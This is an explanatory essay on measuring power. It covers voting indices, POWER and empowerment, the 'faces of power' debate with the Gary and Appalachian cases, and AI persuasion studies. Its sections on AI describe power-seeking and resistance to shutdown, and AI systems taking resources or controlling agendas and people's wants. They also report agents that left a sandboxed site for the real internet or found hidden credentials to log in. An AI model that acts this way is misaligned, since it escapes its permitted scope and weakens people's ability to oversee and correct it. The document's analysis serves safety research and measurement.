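The Investor's stakes carry no votes, so it scores zero in every company, much like the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares.

The Operator can halt payments alone, so it is a minimal coalition of one and scores 1 on that question. It needs the banks' participation to keep payments flowing, and it belongs to no decisive coalition on most other questions.

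The Adviser has no vote either, so its formal score is zero, but it can still change how a group votes. Suppose five officials vote independently on a measure, and the Adviser's recommendation raises each one's probability of voting yes from 70% to 90%. Under majority rule, the probability that the measure passes rises from 84% to 99%, so the Adviser's M is about 0.15. If the vote has to be unanimous, the probability rises from 17% to 59%, and M is about 0.42. The Adviser has the same effect on each official in both cases, but almost three times as much influence over the result under unanimity.

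## Options: how many futures the agent can bring about

Voting indices measure power over one decision at a time. Outside a committee, an agent makes many choices in a row, and each one changes what it can do next. Another way to measure its power is to count the different futures it could bring about, whether or not it wants any of them. This includes the power of an agent that is waiting to act, which a measure of past effects would miss.

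AI researchers use two main versions of this measure. POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the ordinary word) is how well the agent could achieve a goal, averaged over many possible goals. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into the future.

### The definition of POWER

Both measures usually start from a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent acting step by step. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, and the transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each next state given the current state and action. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number for how good it is to be there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away has a weight of γ to the power *t*, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps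 away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of an agent in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from s onward if it chooses the best actions for that reward function. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. E is the average over a range of reward functions. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. If every reward is between 0 and 1, POWER is too.

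The paper works through a small example in which each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a dead end, such as being shut down, the agent collects the same reward for ever whatever it does, so the state scores 1/2, the average of one such number. In another state, the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks whichever is better, so this state scores 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

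A third state also has a neighbour, but the agent must return from it immediately. The state's score is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 0.67 if the agent cares only about the next step and close to 0.58 if it is very patient. A brief option therefore adds less to the score than a lasting one, and how much less depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

### Why the score levels off

The same reasoning gives the score for any number of options. Suppose the agent can reach n states in one step and stay in whichever it chooses. The probability that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ. The average of the largest reward is therefore the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). An agent with nine options scores 0.9, and one with 99 options scores 0.99.

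This is a serious problem for measuring scope, because the score barely changes across the range where we most need to tell local power from global power. A mayor who could choose among 99 lasting futures for a village would score 0.99. An agent that could choose among a billion lasting futures for the whole planet would score less than 0.01 more.

The levelling off depends on the assumption about rewards. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with 99 options can nearly always find one that is almost perfect. If each state instead had a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise a reward of 0, the mayor's 99 options would score about 0.0001, while the billion options would score almost exactly 1. Someone therefore has to choose how hard the goals in the average are to satisfy, and if they are hard enough, POWER can separate local from global power quite well.

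### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as how much control or influence an agent has, and gives the formula

empowerment = max I(A; O)

where A is a sequence of n actions and O is what the agent observes just after the last one. I(A; O) is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits someone would learn about the actions, on average, from seeing the outcome. "Max" means that the agent mixes its actions in whatever way makes this number largest. Engineers call the result a channel capacity, because it is also the most information that a telephone line or radio link can carry.

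If an agent can bring about any of n distinguishable outcomes with certainty, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. That is 0 bits for one outcome, 1 bit for two and 2 bits for four. Empowerment is lower when control is unreliable. If an agent chooses between two outcomes and the chosen one occurs 90% of the time, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits. At 50%, its choice makes no difference and its empowerment is zero.

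| Lasting options | POWER (rewards spread evenly) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.2 bits |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 million | 0.999999 | 19.9 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising by one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles, so it better separates the mayor from the planetary agent. It is also zero at a dead end, which is a more natural score than 1/2 for an agent that can't do anything.

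Turner and colleagues nevertheless prefer POWER, because standard empowerment measures only what an agent can bring about after a fixed number of steps. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, and it does not converge as the number grows. Another example is like a hotel that offers a choice of two dishes at lunch and two at dinner. One guest may choose freely at both meals, while another guest's choice at lunch also fixes dinner. Each guest can bring about two outcomes at either meal, so both have 1 bit of empowerment each time. But the first guest can arrange four different days and the second only two, so the first has more POWER.

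Turner and colleagues accept that one could count whole sequences of states instead of end points. This would fix the problem, giving the first guest 2 bits and the second guest 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of this kind.

They also point out that empowerment ignores goals, which is harder to fix. One heating panel might have a single working control that switches its display between a million colours, while another lets the user choose among four temperatures. The first offers 19.9 bits of empowerment and the second only 2, though nobody wants a million colours. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment can choose the equivalent of the first panel, even when the second would let the person achieve every goal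 they might have. They compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure of how likely a person is to attain each of many goals. In simulations of small random environments, the two measures were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

### Option counts and voting power

Economists have their own tradition of counting options, in work on freedom of choice. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, connect it to voting power through the idea of a menu. An agent's menu is the set of outcomes that it could bring about by changing the preferences it reports, while everyone else's stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter's menu contains both outcomes, and any other voter's menu contains only one. The average size of the menu is therefore

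1 + the probability of being decisive

The three voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes have Banzhaf indices of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and their menus contain 1.75, 1.25 and 1.25 outcomes on average. If we take the logarithm of each menu's size before averaging, a menu of two outcomes counts as 1 bit and a menu of one as 0 bits, so the average is exactly the Banzhaf index. Voting power is therefore a special case of counting options, in which the agent never has more than two.

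Basteck and Lojkine also separate freedom, or power-to, from power over others. Freedom is the menu of outcomes that matter to the agent itself. POWER and empowerment don't make this distinction. In one of their examples, three people take turns choosing from three objects, a, b and c. The second and third people both like a best, then b, then c. The first person can have any of the three objects, and that choice determines whether the second person gets a or b and whether the third gets b or c. The first person's menu therefore has three outcomes for themselves and two for each of the others.

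Their results apply only to procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, which excludes most of politics. But the separation helps with an old difficulty about counting options. If someone who can travel in a blue car is also offered an otherwise identical red one, a simple count of options goes up, although most people wouldn't say the traveller has become much freer. Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes as one if the agent would be indifferent between them under any preferences it might have. When they measure power over others, they apply the same test to the people affected, so an outcome that makes no difference to the agent can still count if it makes a difference to somebody else.

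### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a full list of states and transition probabilities, which nobody has for the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates it from records of what agents did. The method, EELMA, trains neural networks to identify which later observation followed a given earlier one, with and without information about the agent's action. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to identify, the action had a large influence.

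The networks convert texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Without this step, a simple count would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text-based games, a grid with boxes in the way and the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move disks between rods. They could also calculate the true values directly for these games, and EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. When the researchers varied the wording of the observations, EELMA's typical error on the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

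In general, agents that could do more scored higher. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut an agent's empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four areas, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task performance. In the shopping area, where tasks also required reasoning about prices, empowerment had almost no relationship with performance.

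Some of the high scores were misleading as measures of capability. In 40% of its Reddit runs, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated website for the real internet. It scored high because it reached many different pages, but it did badly at its tasks. On a customer-service test where all the models mostly failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up various invalid commands and got different error messages back. The Reddit result is still useful for measuring scope, because the agent really was affecting what it saw outside its intended environment.

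In the experiment most relevant to power, the researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can.) Most of the difference came from the password. The researchers hadn't specified in the method that logging in was important, so a monitor based on it might flag an agent gaining access that its developers hadn't thought to forbid.

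However, EELMA measures how much an agent's actual actions shape what follows, averaged over the situations it gets into, rather than the maximum in Klyubin's definition. An agent that always took the same action in the same situation would score zero, however much else it could have done, because its action would carry no information. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving agents many different goals. But in ordinary use, a system that quietly did its job while waiting for an opportunity could have a great deal of power and still score low. Song and colleagues also note that the measure misses indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions.

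### The world inside the model

POWER and empowerment both describe control over a model whose contents the modeller chooses. Turner and colleagues prove that no POWER score can exceed the average reward of the best state in the model. An agent reaches this maximum if it can get to any state in one step and stay there.

Suppose a model of a warehouse has 99 possible arrangements, and a robot can produce any of them in one step and keep it. With evenly spread rewards, the robot has the maximum POWER of 0.99, even though it can't affect anything outside the building. If the model is extended to include the surrounding town, which can be in any of 100 conditions that the robot can't change, there are 9,900 states, but the robot can still choose among only 99. Its score stays at 0.99 and the maximum rises only to 0.9999, so a reader who saw only these numbers would think the robot almost controlled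 the town.

Dividing empowerment by its highest possible value gives a better measure of how global an agent's power is. The robot has 6.6 of a possible 6.6 bits in the warehouse but 6.6 of a possible 13.3 once the town is in the model, so its share falls from 100% to 50%. However, the share also depends on how finely we describe the town. If the town had 10,000 possible conditions instead of 100, the share would be a third.

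In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses a similar weakness against the argument that AI systems will resist being shut down. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. With 99 such states, Dreamland would score 0.99 instead of 1/2, and for most reward functions, entering it would be better than going anywhere smaller.

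Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, and points out that anyone who gives this answer is no longer relying on the number of states. The point seems right, and it matters for measurement as well as prediction. We can treat counting sheep and counting goats as one option only if we know which differences matter, and to whom.

Some versions of empowerment make this choice explicitly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future that the agent is trying to control. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that the classic definition counts only effects the agent can itself perceive. It would therefore leave out a factory's poisoning of a river that the factory never monitors. This is reasonable if the aim is to make a robot curious, but a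 measure of scope should include what happens to people downstream. Song and colleagues define their version over the true state of the world for a similar reason, although they still estimate it from what the agent sees.

### How far ahead to look

The discount rate determines the time horizon. If each step is a day and γ = 0.99, half of the weight in POWER falls on the first 69 days, and less than 3% falls more than a year ahead. A plan that would give an agent control of a country in five years would barely affect the agent's POWER today. At γ = 0.9999, more than 80% of the weight falls after those five years.

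Patience also changes which positions differ in power. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards are between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains or loses little power from a move it can undo in one step, but a move it can never undo may greatly reduce its power. The measure thus fits the concern about permanent disempowerment well.

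Standard empowerment requires choosing a number of steps instead of a discount rate, and Turner and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. The objection is somewhat persuasive when the agent's discount rate is known. But someone assessing an unfamiliar AI system from outside would have to choose a value for either one, and could reasonably calculate the score for several values.

Both standard definitions also assume that the agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions leads to buying the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a version of POWER based on the best plan the agent knows. In their example, with evenly spread rewards, an agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can find three of the five possible end states, and 5/6 once it can find all five. Its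 power grows although nothing else in the world has changed, as one would expect when an AI system becomes more capable.

### Which goals to average over

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward being shut down and nothing else, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

Turner and colleagues answer this by swapping rewards between states in every possible way. Suppose one state's options include a relabeled copy of another's. Then, for any starting collection of goals, the state with more options scores higher than the other in at least as many swapped versions as it scores lower. The ranking therefore holds for "most" versions of any collection, though the score still depends on the collection.

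Thorstad objects that we can infer little from this about how any particular agent will behave. In one of his examples, a person puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more swapped versions in which the person commits a crime, without making any of them more likely. Similarly, if developers train an AI system reasonably well, its goals are not a random draw from the possible swaps.

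Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers usually try to specify good goals and that some swapped versions are more likely than others, but reply that goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results from perfect planners to a wide range of decision-making procedures. This addresses the complaint that real systems aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because Turner still counts possible goals without showing which ones training tends to produce.

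Thorstad's objection is much weaker if the aim is to measure power rather than to predict who will seek it. A general who would never stage a coup still has the power to stage one, so it makes sense to ask what the general could do with other goals. But the choice of goals can still determine which of two agents is rated more powerful.

Christian Tarsney proves this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In his example, with ten possible outcomes, one agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other agent can triple the weight of any single outcome, giving it a probability of 25% and the rest about 8% each.

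| Goal | Expected value if the agent can rule one out | Expected value if the agent can boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one bad outcome | 1 | 0.92 |
| Get the one good outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather be able to rule out an outcome, while one that is hard to please would rather be able to make an outcome more likely. Without assumptions about the agent's goals, neither position gives more power. Tarsney concludes that a measure of power that makes no such assumptions must either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict what agents will choose.

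The disagreement disappears as an agent's power becomes nearly absolute, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as well placed as any other, whatever the goals. Option measures are therefore most reliable for recognising near-absolute power and for comparing two agents when one can do everything the other can, and least reliable for partly global agents.

A person can have even absolute power in this sense without disadvantaging anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept anyone's suggestion. Each could get any topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power limits another's only when they want different things and won't give way. Thorstad likewise points out that an agent could seek options to help humanity or save the whales. He also notes that POWER matches none of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment.

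### Scoring the three agents

The Operator can either run the payment system or halt it. Suppose that the Investor can choose among 64 distinct portfolios.

| Agent | Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER (rewards spread evenly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Investor | 64 | 6 bits | 0.98 |

The Investor scores higher on both measures, although halting payments for 400 million people matters far more than the difference between most portfolios. Neither measure weights an outcome by its effect on others. The count is also easy to change. If the Operator could halt payments at the start of any one of the next 63 hours, or not at all, it would match the Investor's 64 outcomes and 6 bits.

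Counting outcomes for other people, as Basteck and Lojkine do, doesn't increase the Operator's empowerment. Either everyone can make payments or nobody can, so there are still only two outcomes. If the Operator could cut off each person separately, it would have 400 million bits of empowerment. Empowerment therefore measures how selectively an agent can act, not how much damage it can do. Selectivity is an important part of power, because an operator that can cut off its critics one at a time can control people in ways that an operator with a single switch can't.

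The Adviser's influence is uncertain, so we can't count its outcomes. For a single measure, its recommendation raises the probability of adoption from 70% to 90%, which gives it an empowerment of about 0.05 bits. If the decisions on different measures are independent, these bits add up. The Adviser overtakes the Operator after 22 measures and the Investor after about 130, and with 1,000 measures it has about 47 bits.

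## Control of agendas and of what people want

Voting indices take the question being voted on as given, and M takes what people want as given. An agent that chooses the questions or shapes what people want can therefore get the outcomes it prefers while scoring close to zero.

Political scientists distinguish three "faces of power". The first is winning open disputes, the second is keeping questions off the agenda, and the third is shaping what people want so that they have no grievance to raise.

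### How one face became three

The debate began with Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), which examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl judged the people who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. Different people did so in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

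Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method can only detect power over proposals that somebody makes. They imagined a professor who is unhappy with a university policy and resolves to raise it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. The professor may fear looking disloyal, or may expect to be a minority of one. The minutes record no dispute, so nobody appears to have won. Bachrach and Baratz argued that anyone who creates or strengthens barriers to raising such issues has power. They used the phrase "mobilization of bias" for the values, procedures and rules that let some issues through and keep others out.

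*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. If a hospital accepts complaints only in writing, for example, patients who can't write will go unheard, but the current director may never have thought about the rule. The patients' silence should count towards a measure of the director's power only if a director who wanted to hear from them could end it.

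The sociologist Steven Lukes added the third face of power in 1974. Two parties may agree because one has power over the other. In the textbook *The Nature of Political Power*, Hubert suggests that this could happen if the powerful party controls the media or the schools, or if the weaker party has lost for so long that it no longer thinks it deserves better.

Hubert applies all three faces of power to an imaginary US Senate bill to tax estates worth more than $10 million. The bill fails by 44 votes to 56, so its opponents win the open dispute. The Senate's rules also let a minority block most bills with fewer than 60 supporters, so the bill is really 16 votes short. Hubert also believes that many people oppose the tax because they have been misled into thinking they might have to pay it.

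Lukes changed his position in a second edition in 2005, which added new chapters to the unchanged original essay, according to *Lukes on power* (2010). In 1974 he had held that power always harms the interests of those subject to it. In the new edition he accepted that this was a mistake, since teachers and parents often use power to benefit others. He also accepted that domination is only one kind of power, and that a person's interests can conflict.

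### An agenda-setter without a vote

A small example shows how much an agent can gain by controlling the agenda. Three councillors have to spend a grant on a park, a road or a school.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Road | School |
| Ben | Road | School | Park |
| Cara | School | Park | Road |

A majority prefers the park to the road (Ann and Cara), the road to the school (Ann and Ben), and the school to the park (Ben and Cara). These preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to one of the others. The chair has no vote but decides which two options the councillors compare first. The councillors then vote between the winner and the third option.

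| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road or school | Road | Road or park | Park |
| Park or school | School | School or road | Road |
| Park or road | Park | Park or school | School |

The chair can get any of the three results. Each councillor has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, and the chair's is zero. If Ann were the chair, her index would still be 1/3, although she could get the park whenever she wanted it.

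Each order still leads to a different result if the councillors look ahead. In the first row, they might realise that the road would lose to the park in the second vote, whereas the school would beat it. The first vote is then effectively a choice between the park and the school, and the school wins. A chair who expects this can get the park by using the order in the second row instead.

But the chair needs a cycle to control the outcome. If three voters each rank three options at random, a cycle arises only one time in 18. Otherwise, one option beats both others and wins whatever the order of votes, provided that people vote for what they prefer.

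Leaving options out is a more general source of power, and AI systems use it in RAND's agenda-control pathway. Suppose a city spends $80 million a year on its schools. The councillor with the deciding vote wants to spend $100 million, and dislikes spending too much as strongly as spending too little. If the chair allows a vote only on a proposal to spend $119 million, the councillor will accept it rather than stay at $80 million. The chair has raised spending to $19 million more than the councillor wanted without misleading or threatening anyone.

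### Dirty air in Gary

In real politics, a researcher has to show that a question would have come up if an agent had not kept it off the agenda. The best-known attempt, Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), compares Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

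East Chicago had several steel companies, but Gary depended on one, US Steel, which had founded the city. The company hardly took part in the argument over pollution. When campaigners complained, its executives agreed that dirty air was bad and then did nothing. Local politicians expected the company to oppose regulation, so they avoided the subject for years. A researcher using Dahl's New Haven method would have looked for proposals that US Steel had made or vetoed, and found almost none.

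Crenson inferred the company's influence by using East Chicago as the baseline for Gary. He also analysed interviews with leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that US Steel caused the whole 13-year delay. Gary also had a stronger party organisation than East Chicago, and Crenson thought such organisations had little interest in an issue like clean air, which benefits everyone and so can't be handed out as a favour. The larger sample helps with this problem, but cities where industry seems powerful may also depend on it most for jobs.

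Lukes treated air pollution in Gary, Indiana, as a case of power used against people's interests, on the grounds that nobody wants to breathe poisoned air. Baldwin thinks the central issue is jobs. Lukes repeatedly assumed that cleaner air would not lead to job losses. If it would have, a steelworker could have understood the risks of the pollution and still preferred the wages.

This is a good objection to using Gary as an example of the third face, because it suggests that nobody had to shape the steelworkers' wants. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that US Steel had influence. The workers may have had to choose between jobs and clean air partly because one company controlled so many of the jobs. If Gary would have acted sooner had US Steel wanted cleaner air, the company's wishes made a difference, whatever the workers preferred.

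### Silence in an Appalachian valley

In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) looks back on his 1980 study of why people who live with glaring inequality so often stay quiet when one might expect them to rebel. The study was set in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. *Extending Gaventa* notes that one multinational corporation, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal.

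The residents had serious grievances against both their local politicians and their trade union leaders. Yet, as Seekings's *Powerlessness and Politics* summarises the findings, they voted for conservative candidates in local elections and opposed a union reform movement, even though its demands resembled their own complaints.

Gaventa attributed this to the residents' dependence on the local elite, which controlled access to many of the things they needed and could deny them to anyone who made trouble. A challenge would probably fail and leave the challengers worse off. Each defeat made the next challenge less likely, which left the elite free to strengthen its position. At the extreme, Gaventa argued, people came to accept an unjust arrangement and even to defend it.

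He needed a way to distinguish this from contentment. According to Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the book, he proposed watching what people do when the power over them weakens or outside help arrives, and comparing them with similarly deprived groups under different power relations. If none of this reveals a mechanism, the researcher should conclude that the agreement may be genuine. Without this last step, any silence would count as evidence of power.

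Later events provide a rough version of the test. Activists researched land ownership in the region and found it was very unequal. Their work led to two organisations that now campaign across their states on issues such as mining and taxation. The earlier silence therefore probably wasn't simple contentment. The valley's voting record would not have shown this, since about 80% of voters in its four counties chose Donald Trump in 2016. Gaventa argues that national election results can hide local resistance.

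### Fear, concealment and changed wants

The valley is better evidence for the second face than for the third. People with acute grievances know that something is wrong, so nobody has fully reshaped their wants. Seekings describes their inaction as a rational choice, because a challenge was unlikely to succeed and losing would have serious consequences.

Some people who seem silent may also be resisting out of sight. The political scientist James Scott argued that Gaventa had overlooked resistance that people hid from researchers as well as from elites. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful critiques of his book. Similarly, Seekings found that South African townships between 1973 and 1985 often looked quiet to the central state while residents were settling disputes in their own courts and evading official policy. For example, a Soweto high school principal ignored the rules on teaching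 in Afrikaans and got away with it.

Even when people's wants really have changed, the change may not be due to anyone's influence. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people stop wanting what they think they can't have. For example, a villager might stop wanting to go to university because the nearest one is 500 miles away.

These explanations predict different behaviour. Frightened people should speak up when they can do so safely, such as in an anonymous survey. People who are hiding their resistance should turn out to have been resisting already. If somebody has used false information to shape what people want, those people should stay silent in the survey but change their minds when they learn the truth. A researcher could test Hubert's claim about the estate tax by telling a random half of the tax's opponents how few estates would have to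 pay it, and seeing whether they became less opposed than the other half.

The test works less well when power has shaped people's values as well as their factual beliefs. Someone raised to think that women should not vote might hear every relevant fact and still think so. Lukes would say that this view conflicts with the person's real interests, but somebody then has to decide what those interests are. If the definition of power includes interests, two researchers who disagree about what is good for steelworkers must also disagree about how much power US Steel had.

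Dahl's answer, which Baldwin endorses, was to define power and interests separately. A researcher can first measure how far an agent changed what people want, and then argue about whether the change harmed them. This seems clearly better for measurement, and the researcher can still call the influence harmful. It also avoids the requirement, kept in Lukes's revised view, that power benefit whoever holds it. Baldwin points out that this requirement makes it hard to describe Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which did not benefit Japan.

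### Did Dahl's concept already cover all three?

Baldwin thinks the whole debate was about method, not about what power is. Dahl's 1957 definition, on which M is based, sets no limit on how an agent gets people to act differently. Bachrach and Baratz did not cite that article. They attacked one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, the one that counts successful proposals and vetoes, and ignored the other five. Dahl had also discussed agenda control in a 1953 book with Charles Lindblom, and once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin finds it ironic that so many scholars call Dahl's view one-dimensional.

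Lukes has conceded that the 1957 concept includes the second and third faces. He objects that it is too broad to have guided the research in New Haven, and that a concept of power should show researchers what to look for. Baldwin replies that researchers can get their questions from many other sources.

Baldwin is mostly right. The response in the formula for M can be "the mayor raises the subject" or "the voter wants a lower tax", so the same subtraction works for all three faces of power. But Dahl's 1957 version does not quite cover Gary, because US Steel barely acted. Baldwin reports that Dahl made one fundamental revision, in 1976, when he began to define influence by the agent's preferences instead of its actions, partly to include anticipated reactions.

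The critics also pointed out that a definition covering unmade proposals is of little practical use to someone who has data only on the proposals people made.

### What each face leaves behind

All three faces leave evidence, although it becomes harder to find and interpret.

| Face | What to record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Winning disputes | Who gets their way in open decisions | Some winners only joined the winning side |
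| Controlling the agenda | Options and complaints that never reached a decision | No agenda has room for everything |
| Shaping wants | Changes in stated preferences after exposure, compared with people who were not exposed | People may have changed their minds for good reasons |

The best evidence for the second face often appears when control of the agenda starts to fail. Discard Studies' *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (2014) describes research on communities with industrial pollution. When elites could not prevent a collective challenge, they sometimes stigmatised activists, isolated them, punished them economically or threatened them. These acts are visible and help to explain why other residents had kept quiet.

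For the third face, experiments can now measure changes in opinion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Averaged across conditions, the models moved people's agreement with a political statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved it by 15.9 points.

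Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. If the average effect faded at the same rate, three to four points would remain. That is a modest change from one short conversation, but it could matter in a close vote or if people had such conversations every day.

The experiment shows that AI can change people's stated views, but it doesn't show that the changes go against anyone's interests. Many participants may have heard a good argument for the first time. Still, about 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, which is some reason for concern. Hubert's kind of test suits views that rest on a false claim, since a researcher can correct the claim and see whether the person still holds the view.

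### Scoring the three agents

Like the Investor, the Operator could have influence through anticipated reactions. A finance minister might never propose stricter rules for fear that the Operator would halt payments. An analyst could measure this by comparing how often such rules have been considered in countries with and without a backup payment system.

The Adviser's score changes the most. So far, it has only made recommendations, which raise a measure's chance of adoption from 70% to 90%. Suppose it now also decides which measures officials consider. In one country, there are 100 possible measures each year, and officials have time to consider 20. The Adviser has 20 favourites among the 100. If the officials' list were random, it would include four of them on average.

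| The Adviser's role | Favourites considered | Favourites adopted | Increase due to the Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.8 | – |
| Recommends | 4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Recommends and chooses the list | 20 | 18 | 15.2 |

Choosing the list makes the Adviser 19 times as influential over its favourite measures. For each favourite, the probability of adoption rises from 14% to 90%, so M is 0.76 instead of 0.04. The M of 0.2 in earlier sections applied only to measures that officials were already considering. An analyst who studied only the measures on the list would still calculate an M of 0.2 and miss nearly all of the increase. The Adviser's formal voting power doesn't reflect the increase either, because it remains zero.

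These figures assume that officials find the Adviser's favourite measures as appealing as any others. If those measures were unpopular, officials would adopt fewer of them and might start to ask who was writing the list.

M becomes misleading in a different way if the Adviser also shapes what officials want. Suppose that after ten years of its advice, officials have come to share its views and would take 90% of the measures it favours even without a recommendation. Its M on each measure they consider falls from 0.2 to zero, even though its influence is at its greatest. Comparing these officials with others who never had the Adviser would give 0.2 again, but such officials become harder to find as more governments rely on its advice.

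## What people can still secure for themselves

After ten years of the Adviser's advice, its M may have fallen to zero, and officials may have forgotten how to judge a measure without it. An analyst can discover that they have lost this ability only by studying the officials. The metrics discussed so far mostly apply to the agent that holds power, whereas disempowerment concerns what everyone else loses. The two need separate attention because an agent can gain a great deal of power without reducing anyone else's, and people can lose power even when no particular agent gains it.

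### Why an agent's gain need not be a loss for people

Bales points out that a simple argument for expecting AI to disempower people uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and AI systems will probably gain a great deal of power, so somebody will lose it, most obviously people.

Power-over requires somebody to dominate, so one party's gain in it is another's loss. But several parties can gain power-to at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, while patients who recover can also do more. Carlsmith's argument for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to, so it doesn't imply anything about what people lose.

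The conclusion could still be true, and Bales describes several ways in which an AI system's power-to could reduce people's own. The most direct is taking resources. A system could get more metal by inventing a better way to mine it, which might leave more for everyone, or by taking the deposits that are easiest to reach, leaving people with the harder ones. People can also lose out because of how a system uses its power. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that someone who plants trees or poisons forests shapes the lives of later generations without giving anyone an order. Finally, a system might use its resources to gain power over people, either to direct their labour or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival.

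How much people would lose depends heavily on the system's goals. A trading system that only has to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for extra resources, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped. A system pursuing such a goal without restraint might take resources that people need to live, or treat even slight human interference as worth preventing. Narrow goals don't fully protect people, because many systems that each take a little can together take a lot. Bales mostly leaves that possibility for other work.

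To disempower people by controlling them, a system probably also has to be strong enough to control them but still need their work or be vulnerable to them. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. AI systems might pass through it as they improve, but any system able to control people might already be beyond it.

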